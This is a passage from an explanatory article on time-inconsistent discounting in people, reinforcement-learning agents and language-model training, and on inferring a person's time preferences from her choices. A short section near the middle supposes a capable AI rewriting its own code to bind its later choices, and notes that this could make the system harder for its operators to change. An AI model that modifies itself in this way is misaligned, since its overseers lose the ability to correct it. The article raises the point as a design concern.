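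A person or animal can reverse a choice without being inconsistent. In one model, a blackbird is waiting for fruit to ripen and can watch only one bush. The raspberries should ripen soon. The blackberries are more nourishing but should ripen later, and either might ripen early. The bird starts with the blackberries, partly because they might be early. The longer they stay unripe, the less likely an early crop becomes, and by then the raspberries are nearly due, so the bird switches. A bird that could plan everything in advance would have planned this switch. An AI that sees a user change her mind should therefore consider what she has learned since her first choice before concluding that she has present bias.

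### Would a capable AI rewrite itself?

According to one argument about advanced AI, a time-inconsistent system wouldn't stay that way. It would foresee that its later choices would spoil the plan it now thinks best. If it could rewrite its own code or remove its later options, it would do so, because it would prefer the result under its current discount weights. From then on, it would behave like a resolute agent.

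The argument works for the sophisticated agent in the gym example, which goes home and gets 0 unless a rewrite makes it exercise. The plan is worth +1 with the rewrite, so the agent would give up any amount less than 1 to get it. Lattimore and Hutter make a similar point about an agent that knows it will soon become short-sighted for a time. Such an agent may benefit from giving something up to commit itself in advance.

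An agent that rewrites itself to follow its current weights forever would preserve the bias it had at the time. Suppose a β-δ discounter with β = 0.7 does this on Monday. From Tuesday onwards it discounts at a constant rate, because all its remaining weights include the same 0.7. But its plans still favour Monday, so it might borrow heavily that day and bind itself to repay later. If it had rewritten itself on Friday, it would have favoured Friday instead. A hyperbolic discounter would keep its whole discount curve, measured from the day of the rewrite, and become more patient as that day receded. A designer who copied human discounting into such a system would get neither human discounting nor a constant rate throughout.

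The argument also depends on the agent expecting to change its mind. A naive agent expects to follow its plan, so it sees no need for a rewrite. An agent that does see the need may put it off. Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the effort of rewriting lowers the agent's utility by 10, and each day without the rewrite lowers it by 3. Rewriting today means a loss of 10, but rewriting tomorrow seems to mean a loss of only 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, so the agent waits. If it believes every day that it will do the job tomorrow, it never will. An agent that foresaw this procrastination would accept a delay of at most two days, because the loss from a three-day delay would seem to be 11.

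An agent like Sozou's, which updates on the risk, has no conflict to remove and so no reason to rewrite itself. The argument also assumes that the system chooses by comparing discounted totals. Training with a discounted reward doesn't guarantee that, since training only shapes a policy, which may be a set of habits that never involve such a comparison.

Animals and people provide some indirect evidence. Some of Ainslie's pigeons learned to commit themselves by pecking the early key, so committing oneself doesn't require much intelligence. But Ainslie considers such direct commitments of limited use in everyday life, and Halevy cites experimental evidence that people's demand for them is quite limited. An AI with access to its own code might find commitment much easier than a person does.

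An agent that binds itself against its own later choices may also make its behaviour harder for its operators to change. Designers can remove this motive for self-binding by giving the system time-consistent discount weights from the start. Lattimore and Hutter favour consistent weights for another reason, the difficulty of choosing among several sophisticated policies.

### Can others exploit it?

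Critics of time-inconsistent preferences often argue that a trader could repeatedly charge an agent for trades that leave it back where it started, which economists call a Dutch book or a money pump. Suppose a naive agent with the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + t) is due to receive 10 in two periods. A trader offers it 16 in three periods instead, for a fee of 0.5. The agent values the 10 at about 3.3 and the 16 at 4, so it accepts. Two periods later, it values an immediate 10 at 10 and the 16, now one period away, at 8, so it pays the trader another 1 to swap back. The agent now has the 10 it was originally due and has paid 1.5 in fees.

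The scheme fails against the other agents. A sophisticated agent sees that it would swap back, so it refuses the first trade. A resolute agent accepts the first trade and keeps the 16, and so does an agent that updates like Sozou's, because after two periods it values the 16 at 16 × 3/4 = 12. Even against a naive agent, the trader needs a new pair of rewards for each round, and the agent might learn from its losses.

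Competition between traders also protects the agent. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in a competitive market no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, even if she is time-inconsistent and wrong about her own future behaviour. Rival traders would undercut anyone who charged for such trades, but a monopolist could still exploit her. The 2004 version (Yariv and Laibson) adds that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later.

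One condition of the theorem is that preferences are time-separable, meaning that how much someone values consumption in one period doesn't depend on what she consumes in others. A smoking habit would violate this. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a paper on consumers whose tastes change, notes that such consumers are generally vulnerable to Dutch books and gives a different condition under which markets protect them.

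The forum post *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?* asks why so little money-pumping occurs if hyperbolic discounting is a basic human trait. Laibson and Yariv's result suggests that competition can prevent money-pumping even when people are inconsistent, so its rarity is weak evidence that people are consistent. It also doesn't show that people avoid losses, since the naive agent in the gym example wastes its fee without any trader tricking it.

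An AI purchasing agent could be easier to exploit than a shopper in a competitive market. If it buys everything through one platform, that platform has some of a monopolist's power. A trader who can run a copy of the agent could also test offers on the copy to find out which trades the agent will later pay to reverse.

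## Why do reinforcement learning systems discount, and is the discount factor a value judgement?

Reinforcement learning systems discount mainly because it makes learning easier. A constant discount factor, γ, lets an agent learn from one step at a time, keeps the total reward finite when a task has no end, and reduces the noise in the agent's estimates. Designers often pick γ for these reasons, without meaning to judge how much the future matters. But γ can determine whether an agent takes a small benefit soon or a larger one later.

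### The Bellman equation

An agent that runs for a million steps can't wait until the end to find out whether its first action was a good one. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, lets it learn after every step. The derivation starts from the discounted return. Every reward after the first has at least one factor of γ, which can come outside a bracket:

G = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + γ²R₄ + …) = R₁ + γG′

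The bracket, G′, is the return counted from the next step, and it has the same form as G. Let V(s) be the average return from a state s, and s′ the state that follows. Then:

V(s) = average of [R₁ + γV(s′)]

Suppose a delivery robot with γ = 0.9 values a corridor at 10. It then gets a reward of 1 and reaches a junction that it values at 12. The corridor now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the robot raises its estimate. An agent looking for the best policy uses the same equation, but takes the action with the highest value at each step. Discounting makes these corrections converge. If every estimate is wrong by at most 10, one full round of corrections with γ = 0.9 leaves errors of at most 9, and the next round leaves at most 8.1.

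Simple one-step learning works only if γ is constant. With the hyperbolic function d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the return is R₁ + R₂/2 + R₃/3 + R₄/4 + …. Taking a factor of 1/2 out of the terms after R₁ leaves R₂ + (2/3)R₃ + (1/2)R₄ + …, but an agent that starts at the next step would calculate R₂ + (1/2)R₃ + (1/3)R₄ + …. The value it has learned for the next state is therefore the wrong one to use in calculating the current return. The two sums match only if each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. Strotz's theorem rests on the same condition, so the discounting that keeps an agent time-consistent also allows one-step learning.

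### Reasons for a discount factor below 1

Some reasons for setting γ below 1 come from the task itself, while others concern only how well the algorithm works. A designer can tell them apart by asking whether she would still want the discount if she had unlimited data and computing power.

Discounting makes sense if the task might stop at any moment, because a constant risk of losing later rewards has the same effect as a constant discount factor. If a drone has a 1 percent chance of failing on each step and the simulator leaves this out, setting γ = 0.99 accounts for the risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* gives saving time and energy as another reason to discount, because a discounting agent takes the shorter of two routes to the same reward.

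Discounting reduces the variance of the return, which helps only the learning algorithm. If independent noise of the same size affects every reward, the variance of the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single reward, or about 5 times at γ = 0.9, 50 times at 0.99 and 500 times at 0.999. With more noise, the agent needs more experience to tell which of two actions is better, though unlimited experience would average the noise away.

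When an agent plans with a learned model of the world, discounting reduces the effect of the model's errors. Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 98 percent of the time. A ten-step forecast is then entirely right 82 percent of the time, but a hundred-step forecast only 13 percent. Discounting makes the agent rely less on the distant part of the forecast, which would be unnecessary if the model were perfect.

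The need for finite sums is harder to classify. A reward of 1 per step forever adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2 per step, so an agent that compares undiscounted totals has no basis for choosing between them. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. The problem arises because the task never ends, so tasks that do end don't have it, and discounting is only one way to deal with it.

In practice, researchers seem to discount mostly for algorithmic reasons. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that most leading algorithms maximise discounted reward, while researchers usually judge the results by total or average reward. For example, soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, does badly on Swimmer, a test with a simulated swimming robot, at the common default of γ = 0.99. It can solve the task with a carefully tuned γ, though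 it remains sensitive to the exact value. Someone who tunes γ this way is looking for the value that gives the best undiscounted score.

### Does discounting define an objective at all?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. They argue that in continuing tasks, which have no natural end (controlling the temperature in a data centre, for example), discounting fails to define a goal for any agent that can't represent every possible policy.

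Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. An agent that can store a separate action for each state can always find such a policy. Most real problems have too many states for this, so designers use function approximation, in which a neural network with a limited number of parameters covers all the states. The network usually can't represent the policy that is best in every state, so the agent has to settle for the best one it can represent, but the definition may not determine which one that is. For example, it doesn't rank a policy worth 10 in one state and 4 in another against a policy worth 7 and 8 in those same states.

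To rank them, the designer has to decide how much each state counts. She could weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. Naik and colleagues reject this because an agent that runs forever may never see its starting states again. She could instead weight them by how often the agent visits them in the long run, but then γ makes no difference. Someone who looks in on the agent at a random moment should expect the same reward at that step and at every later one, namely the policy's long-run average reward per step, r̄. The average discounted value is therefore:

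r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ)

Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same, and the policy with the highest average reward always comes first.

Common algorithms don't find that policy at every γ, because they choose whichever action has the highest discounted value in the current state. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that keeps returning to one state, where it can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose either route brings the agent back after five steps and the larger reward arrives on the fifth. The two rewards are then worth 1 and 2γ⁴, so the agent goes right only if γ is above 0.841. (If the larger reward comes five steps later than the smaller one, the threshold is 0.871.) Going right earns an average of 0.4 per step and going left earns 0.2. An agent with γ = 0.8 would therefore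 go left forever and earn half of what it could, even though its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is five steps.

Raising γ far enough fixes this example. A policy is called Blackwell-optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy, and it also maximises average reward. But the designer usually doesn't know in advance how close to 1 γ must be, because that depends on how long actions take to have their effects. Many algorithms also become unstable as γ approaches 1. Adamczyk and colleagues add that the effective horizon must exceed the mixing time, which is roughly how long the agent's behaviour takes to settle into its long-run pattern.

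The title of the 2019 paper is stronger than its argument. Any fixed weighting of states turns discounted value into an objective, and Naik and colleagues accept that such a weighting might suit some applications. Starting states can also deserve extra weight. For example, a pension fund starts with particular members and savings, and its trustees care about what happens from today onwards. But the argument does show that the goal of doing well in the long run can't justify any particular γ in an endless task, so a designer who discounts there needs another reason.

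### Where average reward stands

Average-reward methods use a version of the Bellman equation with no γ in it:

V(s) = average of [R₁ − r̄ + V(s′)]

V(s) now measures how much better than average the agent does when it starts from s. Subtracting r̄ at each step stops the sum from growing without limit. But without γ, errors are no longer guaranteed to shrink with each round of updates. The equation also still holds if the same constant is added to every value, so a network's estimates can drift.

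Researchers have studied average reward for decades, but mostly in small problems. Adamczyk and colleagues found only a few algorithms that combine it with deep neural networks, and added one by adapting soft actor-critic. Their algorithm learned faster and scored higher than three earlier average-reward algorithms across six simulated robot tasks. These comparisons don't show that average reward beats discounting in general, although earlier studies the paper reviews did report an advantage on long tasks.

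Average-reward methods remove the need to choose γ, but the designer still has to decide how heavily to penalise failures. When a simulated robot falls over, these methods typically stand it up again, subtract a "reset cost" from its reward and continue the task. Earlier researchers fixed this penalty at 100. Adamczyk and colleagues tie it to the robot's recent rewards, and say that even defining the best penalty is an open question.

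Events that happen only a finite number of times also have no effect on average reward. A policy that causes a disaster in its first year and then earns 1 per step forever has the same average reward as a policy that earns 1 per step from the start. Blackwell optimality favours the second policy, because any γ below 1 gives the first year some weight. A designer who used average reward as a standard for human well-being would have to justify ignoring the disaster.

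### Training agents that discount differently

A designer who wants hyperbolic discounting can't use the ordinary Bellman equation directly. In 2019 Fedus and colleagues addressed this by treating the hyperbolic discount function as an average of exponentials, as Sozou's model does. An agent can therefore learn separate values for several discount factors, each with its own Bellman equation, and combine them in a weighted average.

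The first test of this method used an agent choosing between paths, where longer paths had larger rewards but a greater, unknown risk of death. The combined estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, while estimates from a single discount factor had errors of 0.566 or more. When the risk followed a different distribution from the one the agent assumed, the advantage nearly disappeared, with an error of 0.235 for the combined estimates and 0.266 for the best single factor.

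The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong exponential agent, in 14 of 19 Atari video games. Fedus and colleagues then trained another agent that learned values for all the discount factors but acted on only one of them, and it did about as well. The gains apparently came from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, with little or no contribution from hyperbolic choices.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* criticises this design because the agent restarts its hyperbolic curve at every step, much like the naive agent at the gym. Its policy may then not be the best one for any fixed objective. The paper's remedy is to let the discount factor in the Bellman equation change with time:

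V(s, t) = best available average of [R + (d(t + 1)/d(t)) × V(s′, t + 1)]

Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) is 1/2 for the first step and 10/11 for the tenth. A resolute agent keeps the discount weights it had at the start, so it has to track how many steps have passed, and its policy depends on that number as well as on the state. It outscored the restarting version in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 percent, and kept a considerable advantage when the restarting version could also see the time. Because both agents discounted hyperbolically, the result concerns how to implement hyperbolic discounting and doesn't show whether an agent should use it.

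Hyperbolic discounting is harder to use in endless tasks because the weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have no finite total, so even a steady reward of 1 has infinite value. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that the value is finite if the hyperbola is raised to a power above 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* suggests capping the ratio of each weight to the previous one just below 1, which makes the curve exponential after a certain delay.

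*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) separates two properties of exponential discounting. Let D(s, t) be the weight that an agent at time s gives to an outcome at time t. Multiplicativity means weights over successive periods multiply, so D(0, 2) = D(0, 1) × D(1, 2). Time homogeneity means only the delay matters, so D(0, 1) = D(7, 8). Under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both. A fixed hyperbolic curve with k = 1 is not multiplicative, since D(0, 2) is 1/3 but D(0, 1) × D(1, 2) is 1/4.

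| Discounting | Weights multiply | Only delay matters | Effect on Bellman learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Yes | Yes | Works, and the policy need not depend on time |
| Hyperbolic, updated as the agent learns about the risk | Yes | No | Works, but the policy depends on time |
| Fixed hyperbolic curve | No | Yes | Fails |
| β-δ, with a β that changes with age | No | No | Fails, and the policy depends on time |

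The time-dependent equation above belongs in the second row. In the last two rows, no policy stays optimal at every date, so Ko and Huh look for the sophisticated agent's solution, an equilibrium policy that the agent has no reason to depart from at any one moment. Their method simulates many futures from the moment of decision and weights each reward by D. It then calculates how the total would change if the current state were slightly different, and picks the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state. Ko and Huh report better accuracy than Bellman-based methods in all three non-exponential cases, but their method needs a simulator or learned model through which it can calculate derivatives.

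Sophisticated agents can have several equilibrium policies. In *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) make some progress on this problem for agents that get a bonus for acting partly at random. They prove that policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces a policy with one that looks better given the current values, converges to an equilibrium for these agents, and that the equation describing the equilibrium has exactly one solution. The usual proof that policy iteration works doesn't apply here, because a replacement can make a time-inconsistent agent's policy worse. Their proof covers tasks with a fixed end date in which the agent can steer the system but can't change how noisy it is.

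### Discounting in language-model training

Developers of language models mostly don't discount. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, found that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. Each step in this training adds one token, a word or part of a word, and the episode ends when the response does. Often the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. Because each episode is finite, the total reward is finite even with γ = 1.

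According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), developers commonly set γ to 1 when training language models because a lower value would penalise long answers. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer shrinks to about 0.61 after 500 tokens and to less than 0.01 after 5,000.

Training recipes also include a setting called λ (unrelated to the hazard rate), which resembles a discount factor but doesn't change the reward that the model is trained to maximise. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from the text so far, and use changes in its prediction to estimate which tokens helped. A change ten tokens later counts towards the current token with weight λ¹⁰. Lowering λ makes these estimates less noisy but more dependent on the critic's accuracy. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) used γ = 1 and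 λ = 0.95 to train a reasoning model, and *TPPO* (2026) set both to 1.

Training can discourage long outputs even when γ is 1. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and this penalty adds up with each token. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* warns that the penalty could stop a model from learning to reason at length.

Some researchers discount on purpose. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) wanted to shorten a model's reasoning without making it less accurate. They discounted only the reward for correctness, and the size of the discount depended only on the number of reasoning tokens. On several sets of mathematics problems, the model's responses became substantially shorter, and it was as accurate as a model trained without discounting.

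Their theory relies on Blackwell optimality. If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, reaches correct answers in the fewest steps. A lower γ may favour a shorter but less accurate policy. Suppose one policy is right 95 percent of the time using 300 tokens and another is right 90 percent of the time using 100. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted value only if γ is above about 0.9997. At 0.999, the accurate policy scores 0.70 and the short one scores 0.81.

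*GEM* (2025), a set of training environments for language-model agents, includes a game in which the agent guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. Agents trained with a smaller γ took fewer turns, approaching the average of about 5.6 that repeatedly halving the range should take. In this game γ is part of the description of the task, because playing well means needing fewer guesses.

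### What γ = 1 leaves out

Setting γ to 1 gives full weight to everything inside the episode and none to anything after it. *TPPO*, for example, sets the value after the end of the response to zero. The discount function is therefore 1 up to the last token and 0 after it, a much sharper drop than in any of the curves fitted to human choices.

If a model is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, the reward is the same even if the code is so tangled that another programmer later wastes a week on it. When a person rates the response, as in the tax-return example, later harm affects the reward only to the extent that the rater foresees it.

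An agent that starts a computation and waits until the next day may take only a few steps, and with γ = 1 the wait does not reduce its return unless the designer penalises delay in the reward function. The training setting alone is therefore weak evidence of how patient the finished model will be.

### When choosing γ is an ethical choice

The choice of γ raises an ethical question when the rewards stand for benefits and harms to people at different times, and changing γ would change which of these the agent brings about. In many systems it raises none. For example, nobody is better or worse off if an agent playing an Atari game scores its points late.

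If a water authority trains an agent to make monthly decisions about a reservoir and its engineers keep the default γ of 0.99, a shortage thirty years away counts for 2.7 percent as much as a shortage today. If the engineers later switch to daily decisions and leave γ alone, a shortage only one year away counts for about 2.6 percent. The switch greatly reduces the weight the agent gives to the future, even though nobody has discussed that change.

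The engineers might have a good reason for some discounting. If the reservoir had a 1 percent chance of closing each month, the original setting of 0.99 would have described the task correctly. But if they chose 0.99 because training was unstable at higher values, the authority can't infer from that choice how much next year's residents should count.

The authority can separate the two questions by deciding how much weight to give shortages in different years, then scoring every trained policy by that standard. The engineers could still use γ to make training work, as researchers do with Swimmer. They should train the agent at several values of γ and compare what it does. If every version releases the same amount of water, the choice of γ makes little difference. If the versions with a higher γ save more water for later droughts, the authority should choose between them itself and explain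 its choice to the people who depend on the reservoir.

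## Can a machine work out a person's time preferences from their choices?

A person's choices depend on both what she wants and how she discounts the future, so a machine that sees only her choices can often explain them in several ways. A realistic model of human planning helps it decide which explanation is likely. But even unlimited observation may not show what she would want if she discounted differently, which a designer needs to know to correct her present bias.

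### Three reasons to skip the gym

Suppose a woman reaches the gym door, then goes home. She may dislike exercise, in which case a helpful assistant might suggest cancelling her membership. She may care little about the future, even when she plans ahead, and the assistant might then look for a sport she enjoys playing. Or she may have meant to exercise and given in to the temptation to leave, in which case it might offer to arrange sessions with a friend who would be annoyed if she didn't come.

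The table gives numbers for each explanation. Going home is worth 0, and the benefits arrive one period after the exercise.

| Explanation | Exercise | Benefits | Weight of benefits | Value of exercising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes exercise | −30 | 30 | 0.95 | −1.5 |
| Discounts steeply at a constant rate | −16 | 30 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Discounts hyperbolically (k = 1) | −16 | 30 | 0.5 | −1 |

The steep discounter and the hyperbolic discounter value exercise equally at the gym door, so a machine can't distinguish them by what they do there. It might distinguish them by their earlier behaviour, because a naive hyperbolic discounter would have paid the membership fee and the steep discounter would not.

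Joining doesn't prove that she is present-biased, though, because she may have discovered only afterwards that she hates exercise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for modelling human error assume a person's policy stays fixed, so they can't account for this kind of learning.

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, where they estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that researchers in each have difficulty when several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate note that a machine that only has to imitate someone can use an incorrect reward function if it leads to the right behaviour. But a machine needs the correct one to serve that person's preferences.

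### Inferring preferences from a detour

Programs that infer preferences usually treat a person's mistakes as random. If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, such a program may infer that she wants to smoke. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe a program that also models systematic causes of mistakes, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting.

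The program contains a model of how a person chooses. She usually takes the action with the highest expected utility (EU), but sometimes picks another. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(α × EU), so a larger α means fewer random choices. Expected utility includes the utility U of the action itself and of whatever she expects to do next:

EU(action, n) = U(action)/(1 + kn) + average of EU(next action, n + 1)

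Here n is the number of steps until the action, which is 0 for the choice a person is making now. A naive person predicts her next action using today's weights, with a delay of n + 1. A sophisticated person predicts it with a delay of 0, because the action will be immediate when she chooses it.

The program then reasons backwards from choices to the person, using Bayes' rule:

P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) × P(person)

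"Person" here means a complete description of someone's utilities, beliefs, k, α, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount. Evans and colleagues treated all values within set ranges as equally likely at the start.

They tried the program on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops. Alice walks towards the café but turns off at the second donut shop. Someone who wanted the café would have kept going, and someone who wanted donuts would have gone to the first donut shop, which was closer.

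Naive hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. Suppose, for illustration, that k = 1, the donuts are worth 6 and the café 10, and the donut shops are four and five steps away and the café seven. At the start, the café has a present value of 10/8 = 1.25 and the nearer donuts 6/5 = 1.2, so Alice sets off for the café. Four steps later, the second donut shop is one step away and the café three. The donuts now have a present value of 6/2 = 3 and the café 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes to the donut shop instead.

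With these distances, Alice takes this route only if the café is worth between 9.6 and 12. She would go to the first donut shop if it were worth less, and would resist the second if it were worth more. Evans and colleagues' program likewise inferred that, if Alice is naive, she likes the café more than the donuts, but not too much more.

Another character, Beth, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second donut shop. The program can explain this route by inferring that Beth is a sophisticated discounter avoiding temptation. If the noodle shop is closed, the program also includes the possibility that Beth may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

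### How the program compared with human judges

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with human judgements, because Alice and Beth are invented and their true preferences can't be checked. In one experiment, 120 people saw two episodes suggesting that the character liked the café, then rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

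In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's, in their own words and without seeing the earlier episodes. People favoured explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences rather than time inconsistency, and the program also scored those explanations higher. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open. Time inconsistency scored lower in the program because it fits the routes only for a narrow range of utilities, as in the example above.

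A final group of 50 people saw the same character choose donuts twice and take the long route to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54 percent of the people thought she did. A program that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the trip to the café as random.

The similarity between 0.59 and 54 percent is weak evidence for the program. The human figure had a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, so its range includes an even split. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.59 is the program's confidence and 54 percent is the share of people who reached a conclusion. People can also misjudge what others want, and Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

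### What unlimited observation can leave open

Evans and colleagues' program was uncertain partly because it had only a few choices to learn from. Skalse and Abate ask what a machine could learn from unlimited observation if it were also given an exact description of how the person discounts.

Here, a behavioural model f is a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy. The reward function is partially identifiable if a different reward function R′ leads to the same policy, so that f(R′) = f(R). No amount of behaviour can then show which of the two the person has.

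Skalse and Abate work out exactly which reward functions a machine would confuse. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, given the person's own discounting. As in Evans and colleagues' model, she chooses better actions more often, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between the values. For naive and sophisticated people, R and R′ therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when:

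Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in a state. A machine can still use either reward function to predict this person in this setting. Problems arise when it uses the reward function with a different discount function.

Two women at the gym door both discount hyperbolically with k = 1. One would exercise for her health. The other gets no benefit from exercise and would go in only because she feels guilty about going home.

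| Reason to exercise | Value of going home | Value of exercising, k = 1 | Value of exercising, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health (benefits of 30) | 0 | −16 + 15 = −1 | −16 + 28.5 = +12.5 |
| Guilt (−15 for going home) | −15 | −16 | −16 |

Each woman prefers going home by a margin of 1, so both go home equally often. Adjusting the other rewards can make their earlier choices match as well. But if both discounted the future at a low constant rate, the health-minded woman would exercise and the guilty woman would still go home. An assistant designed to remove their present bias couldn't determine from these choices whether to send either woman to the gym.

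Skalse and Abate use a similar construction in their proof. At a fork in the road, they add x to the immediate reward on one branch and x/d₁(t) to a reward t steps along the other. Someone with the discount function d₁ values both additions at x, so her behaviour doesn't change. Someone with the discount function d₂ values the delayed addition at x × d₂(t)/d₁(t). If d₁(t) and d₂(t) differ, a large enough x, positive or negative, will change which branch she prefers.

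Their theorem says that if d₁ and d₂ differ at any delay that can occur, there is a task in which every reward function R has a rival R′ such that:

f₁(R′) = f₁(R) but f₂(R′) ≠ f₂(R)

Here f₁ is behaviour under d₁ and f₂ is behaviour under d₂. If d₂ is exponential, R and R′ can even have different optimal policies. A second theorem extends this to nearly every task that is certain to end, provided d₁(1) ≠ d₂(1). The task only needs one non-final state that the person's actions can make more or less likely.

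Even with unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter, an AI may therefore be unable to work out what she would want if she discounted at a constant rate. Likewise, watching someone with a constant rate of γ = 0.9 may not show what she would do with γ = 0.99. An AI that copied the hyperbolic discounter's way of discounting would avoid the problem in the setting where it observed her, but it would also copy her changes of mind.

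The theorems cover only tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps, because total reward under hyperbolic discounting can otherwise be infinite. The second theorem also doesn't apply when the two discount functions are equal at a delay of one step, as they are for a β-δ discounter with βδ = 0.65 and an exponential discounter with γ = 0.65. Finally, the theorems show only that a rival reward function exists, not that it is plausible. A machine with data on how guilty people usually feel about missing the gym could give the guilt explanation a low probability.

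### Estimating rewards and discounting together

Economists often reduce the ambiguity by making assumptions about utility. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated β-δ discounters and set the utility of one option to zero in every state. If that option is going home, this assumption rules out the guilty woman before anyone looks at the data. They note that such choice data can't test it, although it affects some predictions of how people would respond to changes.

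Even with this assumption, any β and δ can explain the choices perfectly, given suitable utilities for the other options. Abbring and colleagues therefore compare situations in which an option has the same immediate utility but different consequences. For example, a gym session may be equally tiring in two different weeks but more useful in the one before a race. If a woman goes more often before the race, the difference shows how much she cares about later benefits.

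Two suitable comparisons usually leave only a finite number of pairs of β and δ that fit the data. The choices must cover at least three periods. With only two periods, the single future period has weight βδ, so β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 give the same behaviour as β = 0.9 and δ = 0.7.

In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ precisely, but not β and δ separately. An assistant with such data might know how much a user values tomorrow relative to today without knowing whether she is impatient in general or present-biased.

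Other results depend on what the researcher assumes and observes. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that one comparison can leave several possible values for a person's discount factor, even when it is constant. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that β, δ and the utilities can all be uniquely determined for a sophisticated agent in a task with a fixed end. The method uses changes in choice probabilities over time and performed well in simulations.

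Observing several people can also help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) infer one shared reward function and a separate constant discount factor for each person. For example, doctors may agree on what counts as a good recovery but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward function that fits everyone, or the only one that fits may be wrong. In tests with more than two people, only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward function to fit, so the researchers could usually identify both the discount factors and the reward function.

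This method assumes that people want the same things. That may be reasonable for doctors following a common standard, but gym members differ in how much they enjoy exercise. The method also assumes constant discounting, so it can't detect present bias.

### When a known bias helps

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known rewards and biases, then tested how well a program could recover the rewards.

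In one test, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in the weight given to speed, and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The program was given this number of steps.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward | Similarity of estimated and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

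The probabilities are converted from the reported error scores, and the similarities come from a separate inference method. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged between the other cars whatever their reward function, so the program did no better than guessing among four possibilities. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed what they wanted.

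The program did much worse when it had the wrong model. When it treated biased people as rational apart from random errors, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead takes a nearby reward because she doesn't consider a distant one. If the program assumes she considered both, it infers that the distant reward can't be much better than the nearby one.

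Programs that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than programs that assumed random errors. Even programs that confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor did better than those that ignored short-sightedness.

These results come from simulated people. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a program needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Their version of hyperbolic discounting also leaves out preference reversals. In their formula, a single reward R that is t steps away is worth R/(1 + kRt). One divided by this value is 1/R + kt, which changes by the same amount for every reward as time passes, so the ranking of two such rewards never changes. The simulations therefore don't show how well a program would do with someone like Alice.

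### Ways to reduce the ambiguity

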